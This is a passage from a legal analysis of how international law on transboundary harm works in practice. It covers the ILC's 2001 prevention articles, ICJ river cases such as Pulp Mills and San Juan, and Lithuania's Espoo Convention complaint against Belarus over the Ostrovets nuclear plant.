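Article 9 tells the states to look for "an equitable balance of interests", and article 10 lists six factors to consider. Suppose the chlorine plant would bring A €25 million a year. Smaller tanks would cost €6 million and reduce the possible deaths in B from 3,000 to 500. An inland site would cost an extra €40 million and remove nearly all the risk to B. The factors then apply as follows:

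- The degree of risk, and the means of preventing, reducing or repairing the harm. The chance of a rupture is low and smaller tanks would limit the damage, but nobody can repair the deaths.
- The importance of the activity to A, compared with the potential harm to B. A gains income, jobs and chlorine, perhaps for its waterworks, while B could lose thousands of people.
- The risk to the environment, and the means of preventing harm to it or restoring it. This probably matters less here, because the gas would disperse and most vegetation would recover.
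- The willingness of A and, as appropriate, B to help pay for prevention. If B offers €3 million towards better tanks, it can reasonably expect more from A. The basic cost still falls on the operator or on A.
- The economic viability of the activity given the cost of prevention, and the possibility of another site, method or activity. The inland site belongs here, as does a process that makes chlorine as customers need it and stores very little.
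- The standards that B applies to comparable activities, and those in regional or international practice. B's objection to the site is much weaker if it allows a similar plant close to one of its own towns.

The list is open-ended, and the International Law Commission gave no factor priority over the others, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. If A calculates average losses, smaller tanks reduce the loss in B from €600,000 to €100,000 a year. Over forty years they save €20 million and cost €6 million, so they are clearly worthwhile. Moving the plant inland as well would save only another €4 million and cost €40 million, so A would refuse.

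B can answer that article 10 compares A's advantages with the *potential* harm, which is €30 billion with the original tanks and still €5 billion with the smaller ones. A can reply that the list also includes the degree of risk, so the low probability counts too. Both positions fit the text. The two states would probably agree on smaller tanks, which make sense on either calculation, but disagree about the site. Applying the list would therefore improve the plant, but A would still decide where to build it.

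### The objection from irreparable harm

Balancing interests may seem the wrong method when the possible harm is irreparable. The people in B's town would get little or nothing from the plant and have no vote in A. Yet if talks failed, A could weigh their lives against its own income and license the plant.

If A proceeds without an agreement, Article 9(3) still requires it to take B's interests into account. The International Law Commission describes this as a measure of self-regulation, and it is weak because A judges its own compliance. The paragraph's last words have more force because they preserve B's rights, so B can still argue that A has breached its duty to prevent harm or that international law prohibits the activity.

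A better reply is that article 3 limits what A may include in the balance. A must try to prevent the harm and, if it cannot fully do so, reduce its likelihood to the lowest point. On this view, A could not use the plant's especially high profits to justify leaving out an effective valve. The commentary gives some support for such a minimum. The Commission writes that B's willingness to pay should not detract from the measures A already owes, and B usually contributes to get protection beyond what is essential for A to provide. The required care also increases with the seriousness of the possible harm.

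But the minimum is not very clear. The Commission also wrote that preventive measures should not make the activity economically unviable. If the only safe version of the chlorine plant were too expensive to run, article 3 would suggest that A should not build the dangerous version, while this remark might let A build it. The Commission regarded articles 3, 9 and 10 as a harmonious whole and did not discuss this conflict. Giving article 3 priority makes more sense. Otherwise the least profitable plants could have the weakest safeguards, and keeping a barely profitable project running is a poor reason to put a foreign town at risk.

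The third reply, precaution, helps in some cases. The Commission accepts that A may have to act with "abundant caution" against serious or irreversible damage before the science is certain. If engineers disagreed about whether a new tank alloy might crack in cold weather, A could not wait for proof before reinforcing the tanks. But where both states accept that the chance of a rupture is 1 in 50,000, little uncertainty remains for precaution to address, and they disagree about whether that chance is acceptable. Precaution also has limits in court. In a dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice did not let Hungary use ecological risks that the Court considered vague as grounds for ending a treaty, although it invited both states to look afresh at the environmental effects.

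The objection is therefore partly right. The articles offer B too little protection before an accident, because they require A to be careful and to listen but do not provide a neutral judge who could stop the plant in time. The objection does not justify a veto for B, since almost any large plant near a border carries some chance of killing people, and a rule against every such chance would give each state control over much of its neighbour's industry. For risks of irreparable disaster, the Commission could instead have required an independent ruling before construction, but opposition to compulsory settlement made that unlikely.

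### The new project on due diligence

The Commission is now returning to due diligence, the standard on which article 3 depends. Ridings became its rapporteur on the topic on 30 May 2025, and the General Assembly took note of the project that December. Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, is mostly preparatory. *International Law Commission*, a summary on her website, describes the report as a review of method, of the Commission's earlier work and of material from the late nineteenth century to the present. The report does not propose amendments to the 2001 articles.

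The main dispute is whether due diligence is a duty in itself or a standard attached to some other duty. In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, a lecture at Cambridge, Ridings (2026) described how scholars have moved from the first view to the second over recent decades. The difference may matter little for the chlorine plant, because article 3 already imposes a duty to prevent harm. It matters more for dangers that no such article covers.

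In the Commission's debate in July 2026, Oyarzábal warned that the Commission might end up repeating the 2001 articles if it treated due diligence and the prevention of transboundary harm as the same thing. If it adopted a much broader duty, it would have to explain how that duty fits with prevention without undermining the articles. Oyarzábal also advised against simply using environmental law as the template for every other field. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had abandoned its study of due diligence because it could not find a method that worked across fields. Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to take a firm position on the nature of the rule.

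Governments had already disagreed about due diligence in the climate proceedings before the International Court of Justice. According to Oyarzábal, most of those that made submissions connected it in some way with the rules on what states must do, rather than the rules on what follows from a breach. Several wanted it to apply without any threshold of significant harm. The first report then went to the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which began its meetings on the Commission's work on 26 October 2026, according to the committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*. Before the second report, the Commission asked governments for examples of their own practice.

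Those examples could matter more than general statements of support. If states regularly investigate and warn of small cross-border risks because they believe they must, the Commission would have evidence for a duty below the 2001 threshold. A might then owe B some care even for the dye works with the basin, where the average yearly loss is €20, though it would be unlikely to owe six months' notice. If states act only on significant risks, the 2001 threshold will be hard to replace.

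## The River Uruguay and San Juan cases

The 2001 articles are not binding in themselves, so a state that wants its neighbour to delay construction during consultations usually needs a treaty. Many such treaties concern rivers, and most of the International Court of Justice's case law on prior assessment and notice comes from river disputes. The Court confirmed these duties each time, but the states alleging a breach won rather little.

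### Timetables in river treaties

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two governments concluded a treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, and created a joint river commission, CARU. The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) quotes the treaty's articles on planned works. A government that plans works liable to affect navigation, the river's flow or its water quality must first inform CARU. CARU then has 30 days to decide provisionally whether the works might cause the other state significant damage. If it decides they might, the planning state must notify the other state through CARU and provide enough technical data for that state to judge the likely effects.

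The notified state has 180 days to reply from the day it receives a complete file, and CARU can extend this period for a complex project. The other state may build if it receives no reply. If the notified state objects, it must identify the harmful features, give technical reasons and suggest changes. The two states then have another 180 days to negotiate, after which either can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Without extensions, the whole procedure takes at most 390 days.

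The screening stage is probably the best part of this design. CARU decides by agreement between the two states, so neither state's delegates can decide alone whether a Uruguayan project is dangerous. If CARU fails to reach a decision, the planning state must still notify its neighbour, so Uruguay's delegates cannot avoid notification by withholding agreement.

The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention covers shared rivers and lakes generally. It came into force in 2014, but only a minority of states have joined it, and neither Ethiopia nor Egypt had done so when Ethiopia built its large dam on the Nile. Article 11 requires states to exchange information about the possible effects of any planned works, good or bad. Article 12 requires formal notice of works that may have a "significant adverse effect" on another state, but the planning state itself decides whether its works meet that threshold.

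The notified state has six months to reply, and can ask for six more if the evaluation is especially difficult. During this time the planning state may not start or permit the works without the notified state's consent. If the notified state objects that the works would be inequitable or would cause significant harm, the two states must consult. Article 17 then suspends the works for a further six months, but only if the notified state asked for this when it replied.

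| | 1975 Statute | 1997 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether notice is due | CARU, within 30 days; a deadlock means notice is due | The planning state |
| Time to reply | 180 days, which CARU can extend | Six months, plus six on request |
| Building during the reply period | Forbidden | Forbidden without consent |
| Building during talks | Forbidden for up to 180 days | Forbidden for six months if the notified state asks in its reply |
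| No reply | The planning state may build | The planning state may build as notified, subject to its other duties |
| No notice | No special procedure | The neighbour can demand notice, giving reasons, and can ask for a six-month suspension during the talks that follow |
| Urgent works | No exception | May start at once to protect public health, safety or equally important interests |

Under the convention, if a state ignores a notice and later claims compensation, the planning state can deduct costs it would not have incurred had that state objected. A planning state that relies on the exception for urgent works must formally declare the urgency without delay, send the relevant data and consult its neighbours if they ask.

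### Two mills at Fray Bentos

In July 2002 the promoters of a pulp mill planned by the Spanish company ENCE gave Uruguay an impact assessment for a site near Fray Bentos, across the river from the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. CARU asked Uruguay for a copy in October and again the following April. In May 2003 Uruguay sent a summary written for the public. CARU asked for more information in August and September. On 9 October Uruguay granted the mill its initial environmental authorisation, and 18 days later it sent Argentina the assessment.

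Botnia, a Finnish company, planned a second mill a few kilometres downstream. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes the mill as one of the largest in the world. CARU asked Uruguay for details in November 2004, received no documents, and could not act when Uruguay authorised the mill in February 2005. Uruguay approved ground clearance in April, an adjoining port in July, and a chimney and concrete foundations in August. Argentina received the file on this mill between August 2005 and January 2006.

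Meanwhile, the two presidents had agreed to negotiate. Starting in August 2005, a technical group met twelve times while Botnia kept building its mill. Uruguay declared the talks a failure on 31 January 2006, and Argentina did the same on 3 February. Argentina sued in May, but in July the court declined to order interim measures. ENCE gave up its site that September. Botnia's mill began operating in November 2007, and the court gave its judgment in April 2010.

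### What Uruguay should have done first

Uruguay pointed out that the companies had told CARU about the mills, but the International Court of Justice held that this could not replace information from the state. Uruguay should have informed CARU once its authorities received each project for initial authorisation, and before they granted it. CARU did not need a full impact assessment at that point, because it only had to decide whether the procedure applied. But Argentina should have received the full assessment before Uruguay decided whether the mill was environmentally acceptable, so that Argentina could help make sure the assessment was complete.

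Uruguay's domestic law allowed it to issue the permits before notifying Argentina, but neither that law nor two side agreements with Argentina excused it from the treaty procedure. The first agreement was an understanding about the ENCE mill that the foreign ministers reached in March 2004. The judges accepted that two states may replace a treaty procedure with another one for a particular project, but Uruguay never sent the information it had promised under the understanding. The second agreement set up negotiations in 2005, and Argentina did not waive its right to notice or accept the mills by joining them.

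The court also held that Uruguay could not build or authorise building during the procedure. The statute expressly says only that a state may go ahead if its neighbour does not object, but the judges reasoned that negotiations would be pointless if the state did not have to wait for them. Uruguay had conceded that a state must wait during talks but argued that this did not cover preparatory work such as foundations, which the court rejected because foundations are part of a mill.

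This reasoning goes further than the Lac Lanoux award, which required a state to stop work only if it had undertaken to do so. The court based the standstill on the purpose of the 1975 Statute, but added that the Statute was consistent with general international law, which requires states to cooperate in good faith. A state without a river treaty can therefore argue that consultation always implies some standstill. The argument is a good one, but it does not settle how long the standstill should last.

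### Building at one's own risk

Argentina claimed that Uruguay also had to wait for the court's ruling once the talks had failed. The judges rejected this because the statute let them settle disputes about its meaning, not decide whether a project could go ahead. Once the negotiation period ended, Uruguay could build "at its own risk". This was the more sensible reading. Argentina's lawsuit took nearly four years, and if filing it had halted the project, Argentina could have had something close to a veto, which the statute did not give it.

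The court's choice of date is harder to defend, because it let Uruguay benefit from the last deadline in a procedure it had largely ignored. The court treated the negotiation period as having expired on 3 February 2006, when both sides had declared the talks a failure. But Uruguay had skipped the earlier steps, and Argentina had spent months negotiating without a complete file over a mill already under construction. Under the statute, the reply period starts only when the file is complete. If Argentina had received the last documents at the end of January 2006 and used both 180-day periods in full, Uruguay would have had to wait until early 2007.

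### The pollution claims and the remedy

Argentina also claimed that the mill was polluting the river. The International Court of Justice found, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive duties. Argentina had to prove its factual claims, and the judges held that a precautionary approach did not shift this burden to Uruguay. The evidence was thin in places. The mill accounted for about 15 of the roughly 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus that entered the river each year. On 9 January 2008, chlorinated compounds in the mill's waste water measured more than double the permitted level, but Argentina could not show that this was more than an isolated episode. Its case on dioxins relied partly on a single contaminated fish from a species that migrates widely.

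Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma dissented jointly, mainly because of how the court had handled the scientific evidence. Each government had produced its own studies, and some of its experts had appeared as advocates, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The two judges thought the court should have appointed independent experts instead of resolving these technical disputes by itself. Their criticism of the method is persuasive, but it does not show that independent experts would have found pollution.

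Argentina asked the court to order the mill dismantled, award compensation and require guarantees that Uruguay would follow the procedure in future. The court instead declared, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, and considered this declaration sufficient. Dismantling the mill would have been an inappropriate remedy for a procedural breach, because Uruguay had been free to build after February 2006 and had not breached any substantive duty. For the same reason, the court awarded no compensation for Argentina's alleged losses in tourism and farming. It considered guarantees unnecessary because it presumes that a state will act in good faith after losing a case.

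Demolition would have been excessive, but Uruguay paid no compensation for allowing work on the site to start almost ten months before it was entitled to. The judgment did require both countries to let CARU monitor the river, and it required Uruguay to keep monitoring the mill.

### Impact assessment as custom

The judgment is best known for its treatment of impact assessment, which the 1975 Statute did not expressly require. The International Court of Justice read the requirement into the duty to prevent pollution because the practice had become so widely accepted that it "may now be considered a requirement under general international law". The requirement applies where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, particularly on a shared resource. A state that skips the assessment also fails to show due diligence.

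Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration had already called for assessments, but after 2010 a state could invoke a binding duty, even against a neighbour with which it had no relevant treaty. *The Pulp Mills Case between Argentina and Uruguay* (McIntyre, 2011) treats this as a major development because it makes assessment both a free-standing duty and a condition of effective notice. The court's support for the rule was rather brief. It did not survey state practice, and it did not need to, because Argentina and Uruguay both accepted that an assessment was necessary but disagreed about what it had to contain.

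Argentina gained little on the question of what an assessment must contain. The Court found that general international law does not specify the content, so each state decides it in its own legislation or when it considers the permit. The state must take account of the project's size, nature and likely effects, and must exercise due diligence. The assessment must be done before the project begins, and the project must be monitored afterwards.

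Argentina had argued for more detailed requirements, based on UN guidelines from 1987 and on the Espoo Convention, a European treaty that neither country had joined. It complained, for instance, that Uruguay had not compared alternative sites, but the court noted that Botnia had evaluated four. One had too little fresh water and was an important bird habitat, another was too close to homes and cultural sites, and a third had too little flow in the dry season. The judges also found that the instruments Argentina cited created no duty to consult the people who lived along the river. Uruguay had consulted them anyway, and at a public hearing in Fray Bentos people from both countries submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns.

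Due diligence must require some minimum content in an assessment. A state could hardly satisfy it by having the chlorine company fill in a one-page form that does not consider wind. But the court did not give an example of an inadequate assessment, which makes it difficult for an affected state to know when it has a case. In the San Juan litigation five years later, Judge Dalveer Bhandari proposed that international law should prescribe minimum contents, but the majority again left the contents to each state.

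### Dredging and a road on the San Juan

The lower San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, while its right bank belongs to Costa Rica. In 2010 Nicaragua was dredging the river to improve navigation and had also dug a channel through disputed wetland, where it stationed troops. Costa Rica sued, then started building a road along its own bank. Nicaragua sued over the road in December 2011, and the court joined the two cases.

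Each country accused the other of failing to assess and notify. The test in the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) has three steps. Before starting any activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must determine whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. If there is, it must carry out a full impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult its neighbour where this is necessary to work out preventive measures. The court repeated this last condition in its 2025 climate opinion. In the 2015 judgment, the court also said that the duty to assess is not limited to industrial projects.

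The International Court of Justice (2015) found no environmental breach in Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River, but held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of its road. Costa Rica mainly feared that the dredging would draw water from the Colorado River, a branch that carries about 90 per cent of the San Juan's flow through Costa Rica. In 2006 Nicaragua had studied the effects on its own environment and also concluded that the Colorado would not lose a significant amount of water. Experts for both countries later agreed. Nicaragua estimated the loss at less than 2 per cent of the Colorado's flow, and Costa Rica did not suggest a higher figure. The judges therefore found no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua owed Costa Rica neither an assessment nor notice. At the hearings, Nicaragua promised to conduct a new study, and to notify and consult Costa Rica,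 before substantially expanding the dredging.

The road, Route 1856, was to be nearly 160 kilometres long and follow the river for about 108 of them, according to the International Court of Justice's *Certain activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), an official summary of the judgment. Much of it lay close enough to the bank for eroded soil to wash into the water, and it passed near a protected wetland in Nicaragua. Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment and concluded that a modest road posed little risk, but it could not produce evidence of that assessment. It later carried out several environmental studies, but the judges held that these could not replace a prior assessment because they covered the effects of stretches already built.

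Costa Rica also pleaded an emergency. It said that it needed the road to reach and, if necessary, evacuate border communities after Nicaragua had sent troops into the disputed area, and that its own law exempted emergency works from impact assessment. The judges answered that domestic law determines what an assessment contains, but not whether international law requires one. They also found no emergency on the facts. The road would take years to build and gave access to only part of the area. Costa Rica had not shown an imminent threat of fighting in the regions the road crossed, and it declared the emergency only after work had begun.

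Because the defence failed on the facts, the court did not decide whether customary law has an emergency exception. The rule for urgent works in the 1997 convention is a plausible model for one. It would excuse a state that reinforces a failing dam overnight, but not one that spends several years building a road. Even for the dam, the convention lifts only the waiting periods, and the state must still tell its neighbours what it is doing.

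The court found that Costa Rica should have assessed the road, and therefore declined to examine whether it should also have notified Nicaragua. This follows from the court's test, under which the duty to notify depends on the result of the assessment. But the outcome is odd, because the court held Uruguay responsible for each of the several procedural duties it had breached, while Costa Rica avoided a ruling on its failure to notify because it had skipped the assessment.

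Nicaragua also failed to show that the road had caused significant harm, since the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment. The court again treated a declaration as a sufficient remedy, although Costa Rica would have to assess any further works that carried a risk of significant harm. Nicaragua had to pay compensation for the channels it had dug in the wetland, because the court found that they were on Costa Rican territory. In 2018 the court set the amount at about $379,000. It had the power to award compensation for environmental damage, but had not done so for procedural failures alone.

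### The Silala and the threshold for notice

The Silala rises from springs in Bolivia, within a few kilometres of the border, and flows into Chile's Antofagasta region. In 1928 workers built channels on the Bolivian side. The International Water Law Project's *Preliminary Reflections on the ICJ Decision* (2022) reports that Chile attributed the channels to concerns about water quality, while Bolivia said they were meant to send more water downstream. Chile brought the case in 2016. The University of Geneva's *The Platform for International Water Law and the Dispute* notes that the two countries had no agreement on the river and had not ratified the 1997 convention. The court therefore had to apply customary law.

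*La disputa sobre las aguas del Silala entre Chile y Bolivia* (López Escarcena, 2024) describes how the court found that Chile and Bolivia agreed on most of the claims by the time of the judgment, and how it rejected the rest. The two governments still disagreed about when Bolivia had to notify Chile. Chile wanted notice of any measure that might have an adverse effect on the shared water, whereas Bolivia accepted a duty only where there was a risk of significant harm.

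In *Dispute over the Status and Use of the Waters of the Silala* (2022), the International Court of Justice agreed with Bolivia that customary law requires a state to notify and consult the other states on a river only about planned activities that pose a risk of significant harm to them. The court did not accept that the broader duty in article 11 of the convention, to exchange information about all planned measures, had become custom, because it found no general practice to support it. Bolivia had planned or built only minor works, such as fish ponds and a few houses, and Chile had not shown that these posed any risk. The court rejected Chile's claim but encouraged the two countries to keep consulting each other.

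This threshold makes sense for fish ponds but is less satisfactory for projects whose effects are uncertain. The International Law Commission, which drafted the convention, intended a "significant adverse effect" to be a lower threshold than significant harm. Suppose an upstream state expects a diversion to reduce a river's summer flow by 5 per cent, which farmers downstream could probably manage without. Under the convention, the downstream state would have a good claim to notice and could check whether the real figure is closer to 15 per cent. Under custom, the upstream state could reply that a 5 per cent loss poses no risk of significant harm, and the downstream state might not see the calculation in time to challenge it.

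### Self-screening and cheap breaches

The main criticism of these cases is that a state can decide for itself that its project is harmless and never notify anyone. John Dugard, the judge Costa Rica appointed for the San Juan case, raised a related problem in a separate opinion. The majority had relied partly on expert evidence given years after the dredging began. If judges assess risk in hindsight, a state can skip the assessment and later defend itself by showing that no harm occurred. In the chlorine plant example, A could build the plant without checking where the gas might go, run it for ten years without a leak, and then argue that it had never owed B an assessment.

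The judgment does not fully support that defence. Costa Rica's road had not caused significant harm either, but Costa Rica still lost because the risk had been apparent from the plans. Nicaragua at least had a study from before the dredging, and both sides' experts later confirmed its conclusion. The court also wrote that a state must ascertain the risk before it starts, so a state that never checks should be in breach whatever happens afterwards. But the judges did not say this explicitly or specify how thorough the initial check must be, and Dugard's worry is justified until they do.

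In her separate opinion, Judge Joan Donoghue doubted that notice should always have to wait until an assessment has confirmed the risk, since the state of origin may need to hear from its neighbour to decide what the assessment should cover. A state that designs the study alone could easily leave out its neighbour's schools and hospitals.

Partial remedies already exist. Under the 1997 convention and the 2001 articles, a state that suspects harm from a neighbour's project can demand notice, and the neighbour must give a reasoned answer. This helps only if the state hears of the project in time. CARU's 30-day screening is better, because the commission should learn of every project large enough to affect the river and neither state can end the procedure alone. The screening is also a small burden when the project is harmless. But it works only if governments use it, and Uruguay left the commission's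 letters unanswered.

A second criticism concerns the consequences of breaching the procedural duties. Uruguay and Costa Rica each breached them, finished or continued their projects, and received only a declaration of breach. A government that expects its project to prove harmless may reasonably conclude that it can save time by giving notice late. A state that builds at its own risk could still be ordered to dismantle the project if it breaches a substantive duty. That possibility should worry the owner of a plant that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but it does not encourage notice of a plant that the owner believes is safe.

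Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued that a state's failure to follow its procedural duties can be an important sign that it has also breached its substantive ones. A court could develop this by requiring a state that skipped an assessment to prove that its project was safe, at least where the missing study would have recorded the condition of the river beforehand. The state would then bear the uncertainty it had created. This rule would probably not have changed the result in the pulp mills case, where both governments had collected large amounts of data and the court found that Argentina had not been at a disadvantage. But it would help a state whose neighbour built in secret and kept no records.

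An early order to stop work would be even more useful. Argentina asked the court to halt construction in 2006, when the mill was unfinished and a delay would have cost far less than demolition. The court refused because it did not accept that construction would create a fait accompli, and pointed out that Uruguay bore the risk of having to take the mill down. Four years later the mill was running, and dismantling it was no longer a realistic remedy for a failure to give notice.

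## The Espoo Convention and the Ostrovets nuclear plant

In the river cases, states could largely decide whether a project was risky and what an assessment had to contain. The Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context, which Argentina tried to rely on in the pulp mills case, deals with both problems by listing the projects it covers and setting a minimum content for assessments. It also has a committee that examines complaints. Governments adopted the convention at Espoo, Finland, in 1991, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Belarus was a party but built a nuclear power plant some 50 kilometres from the capital of Lithuania without following the convention's rules.

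### Which projects the convention covers

The Espoo Convention covers a project only if it is listed in Appendix I and is "likely to cause a significant adverse transboundary impact". The current list, in UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), has 22 entries, including oil refineries, nuclear reactors, integrated chemical installations, large dams and pig farms with more than 900 sows. It would have covered Botnia's mill on the River Uruguay, because it includes pulp works that make at least 200 tonnes a day. Costa Rica's road would probably have fallen outside it, since the entries on roads are for motorways, express roads and long stretches with four or more lanes.

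The Espoo Convention lists the activities it covers, which avoids arguments about whether a kind of activity is dangerous enough to count, but governments are slow to update the list. They agreed on the present version in 2004, and it took effect only in 2017. If a project is not listed, either state can ask for talks about it, but the convention's duties apply only if both agree. The convention also excludes effects that are "exclusively of a global nature".

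The word "likely", read literally, could leave out most reactors, as it could the chlorine plant under the Rio Declaration. In practice, the convention's Implementation Committee has expected a state to notify its neighbours unless it can rule out significant harm to them. This brings the test closer to the one in the 2001 articles.

### From notice to decision

The state of origin must notify affected states as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. If A advertises the chlorine plant to its own residents in March and writes to B in June, A has broken this rule. The notice must describe the project, what A knows about its effects abroad and the decision A has to make, and must give B a reasonable time to reply. If B declines to take part or does not reply in time, A owes it nothing further under the main procedure.

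If B does take part, A can ask it for information about its own territory, such as where its schools are. B should also have a chance, where appropriate, to help decide what the study will cover. This partly meets Judge Donoghue's concern in the San Juan case that a state working alone might study the wrong things. The assessment must then contain at least:

- a description of the project and its purpose
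- reasonable alternatives where appropriate, such as another site or technology, and the option of not going ahead
- the environment that the project and its alternatives are likely to affect
- their possible effects, with an estimate of how significant these are
- measures to keep the harm to a minimum
- the prediction methods, assumptions and data
- gaps in knowledge and other uncertainties
- where appropriate, plans for monitoring and for analysis after the project starts
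- a summary for non-specialists

The Espoo Convention requires much more than customary law does. Engineers in the affected state can see, for example, which wind data the state of origin used and how sure it was of the result. People in the affected state must also have the same opportunity to comment as people in the state of origin, a right that became important in the dispute over the British nuclear plant at Hinkley Point.

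Once the assessment is complete, A must consult B without undue delay. The two states must agree at the start how long the talks will last, and they can discuss alternatives, including not building at all. The convention sets no fixed waiting period like the 180 days in the River Uruguay statute, but A cannot properly decide before the talks end, because its final decision must take "due account" of the assessment, the public's comments and the outcome of the talks.

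The duty to take "due account" is close to France's duty in Lac Lanoux to give Spanish interests a reasonable place in its scheme, and it also leaves the decision with A. However, A must send B the decision and the reasons for it, so B can see whether A answered its objections. If either state learns something before work starts that could have materially changed the decision, it must tell the other, and either can ask for talks on revising the decision.

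After the project begins, either state can require the other to discuss whether to carry out a post-project analysis, which checks the original predictions and looks for cross-border harm. The affected state cannot insist on the analysis itself. If an analysis gives either state reasonable grounds to conclude that there is significant harm, or a new risk of it, that state must inform the other at once, and the two must consult on what to do.

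### Outside checks on the state of origin

If state A does not notify state B of a project listed in the Convention, B can demand enough information to discuss whether significant harm is likely. If they still disagree, either state can take that question to an inquiry commission. Each state appoints one expert, and the two experts choose a president who has no connection with either state. A cannot block the inquiry by refusing to appoint an expert, because UNECE's executive secretary then arranges the appointment. The commission has two months to give its opinion and can take up to two more. Its opinion is not binding, but A can no longer settle the question just by declaring the project harmless. Romania obtained such an inquiry into a Ukrainian canal in the Danube delta.

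The Implementation Committee, which consists of representatives of eight parties, hears complaints from states that another state has broken the convention. It can also take up a case on its own initiative, for example after a letter from an environmental group. It sends its findings to the Meeting of the Parties, where all the member governments decide whether to endorse them. The Committee is not a court, and the convention calls this procedure "non-adversarial and assistance-oriented".

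The United Nations' treaty status record, *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, lists 45 parties, including the European Union and all its members. The United States and Russia, whose state nuclear company built the Ostrovets plant, signed the convention but never ratified it.

In 2001 the parties agreed to open the convention to countries outside the UNECE region, which covers Europe, North America and parts of Asia. No such country can join until every state that was a party in February 2001 has ratified the amendment. In June 2026 the EU was still urging the United Kingdom and Armenia, the two states whose ratifications were missing, to ratify it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026).

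### How Belarus chose the site

Belarus planned two Russian-designed reactors at Ostrovets, near the Lithuanian border. The plant takes its cooling water from the river Lithuanians call the Neris, which flows on through Vilnius. In June 2011, Lithuania complained to the Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee. According to the Lithuania Tribune, Lithuania argued that Belarus had not justified the site or shown how it would keep the plant safe and protect the river.

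The Committee largely agreed in April 2013. It found breaches of the rules on informing the Lithuanian public, distributing the assessment for comment, the content of the assessment and the search for alternatives, according to 15min's *Espoo Committee* (2013), a Lithuanian news report. The most serious finding was that Belarus had chosen the site before telling Lithuania, according to Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*. Lithuania's main objection was to the location, and consultation after the site was chosen could improve the plant but was very unlikely to move it.

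The two governments also argued about documents and hearings. In May 2013 Belarus agreed to update its assessment, and in June it sent Lithuania a report of about 1,000 pages. A document published by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, describes the Lithuanian version as "lost in translation", citing the word "plant", which can mean flora or a factory. The Baltic Course reported that Lithuanian ministries and the nuclear safety inspectorate concluded that the Lithuanian text was poor, contained no analysis of alternative sites and did not address their safety concerns.

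The convention has no rule on translation, so Lithuania's complaint depended on the requirement of equal opportunities for the public on both sides of the border. This is a good basis for the complaint, because a resident of Vilnius who cannot understand the report does not have the same chance to comment as a Russian speaker in Ostrovets. The same reasoning applies to hearings. Belarusian officials had presented the project in Vilnius in March 2010, but Belarus held the August 2013 hearing on the updated report in Ostrovets. Lithuania did not accept this as a proper hearing for its own public.

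Construction of the first reactor began that November and continued after the Meeting of the Parties confirmed in June 2014 that Belarus was in breach. The Meeting asked Belarus to work with Lithuania on complying and to approach the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for an independent assessment of the site, according to NucNet's *Belarus nuclear plant in non-compliance with Espoo Convention*.

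The next decision was due in June 2017, at a session that Belarus hosted in Minsk. The parties postponed it to a special session in February 2019, as the Council of the European Union's *Non-compliance case concerning the Ostrovets nuclear power plant* records. At that session, more than five years after construction of the first reactor began, they found that Belarus had breached the convention in selecting the site. According to the decision, as quoted in Charter97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*, the assessment mentioned alternative locations and selection criteria but did not give "sufficient information to support and justify" choosing Ostrovets.

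### Belarus's defence

Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) replied that the Committee had never explained what information was missing. It added that neither the convention nor the Committee's rules define "sufficient", and that Belarus had been unable to comment officially on the claims against it.

The first two points have some force. Appendix II requires a description of reasonable alternatives "where appropriate", and does not specify how fully a state must justify its preferred site. If the Committee did not identify the gaps, Belarus could hardly know how to fill them. Still, a state must give the reasons for its final decision, and a list of rejected sites is of little use to a neighbour without an explanation of why they were worse. The argument also does not answer the 2013 findings, because Belarus committed a breach by telling Lithuania about the site only after choosing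 it, however much information it provided later.

It is harder to judge whether Belarus had a fair chance to comment in 2019. By 2023 at the latest, the Committee was considering comments on its draft decision from Belarus, Lithuania and the EU, according to its report for UNECE. Belarus and Lithuania also sent the Committee annual reports and commented on each other's.

Belarus could also cite the IAEA, whose January 2017 mission found that the plant's design took account of site hazards such as earthquakes and floods. Lithuania objected that the mission had not examined how Belarus chose the site. Both could be right, since a site can be safe enough for a reactor and still be a worse choice than one further from a capital city. The convention requires a state to examine the alternatives even if its preferred site is acceptable.

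Belarus has also called the complaints political. Lithuania did have interests besides safety. It had planned its own new nuclear plant until voters rejected the idea in a 2012 referendum, and it wanted to depend less on electricity from the east. Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Lithuania elected to Implementation Committee* that the parties elected Lithuania to the Committee at one of the sessions that confirmed Belarus's breach. This probably did not reassure Belarus, although a state that brings a complaint may not take part in adopting the Committee's report on it. Almost any affected state will have political reasons for objecting to a reactor near its capital, but Lithuania's motives do not affect whether Belarus gave notice in time.

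### Two reactors and a boycott

The first reactor began supplying electricity on 3 November 2020. Five weeks later the parties reaffirmed the breach and told Belarus to apply the convention properly in future, according to the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply*. The second reactor joined the grid in May 2023. At their session that December, the parties unanimously reaffirmed the breach and noted that Belarus had made insufficient progress on the Committee's recommendations, the Lithuanian Environment Ministry's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* reports. They also found that Belarus's national law did not comply with the convention.

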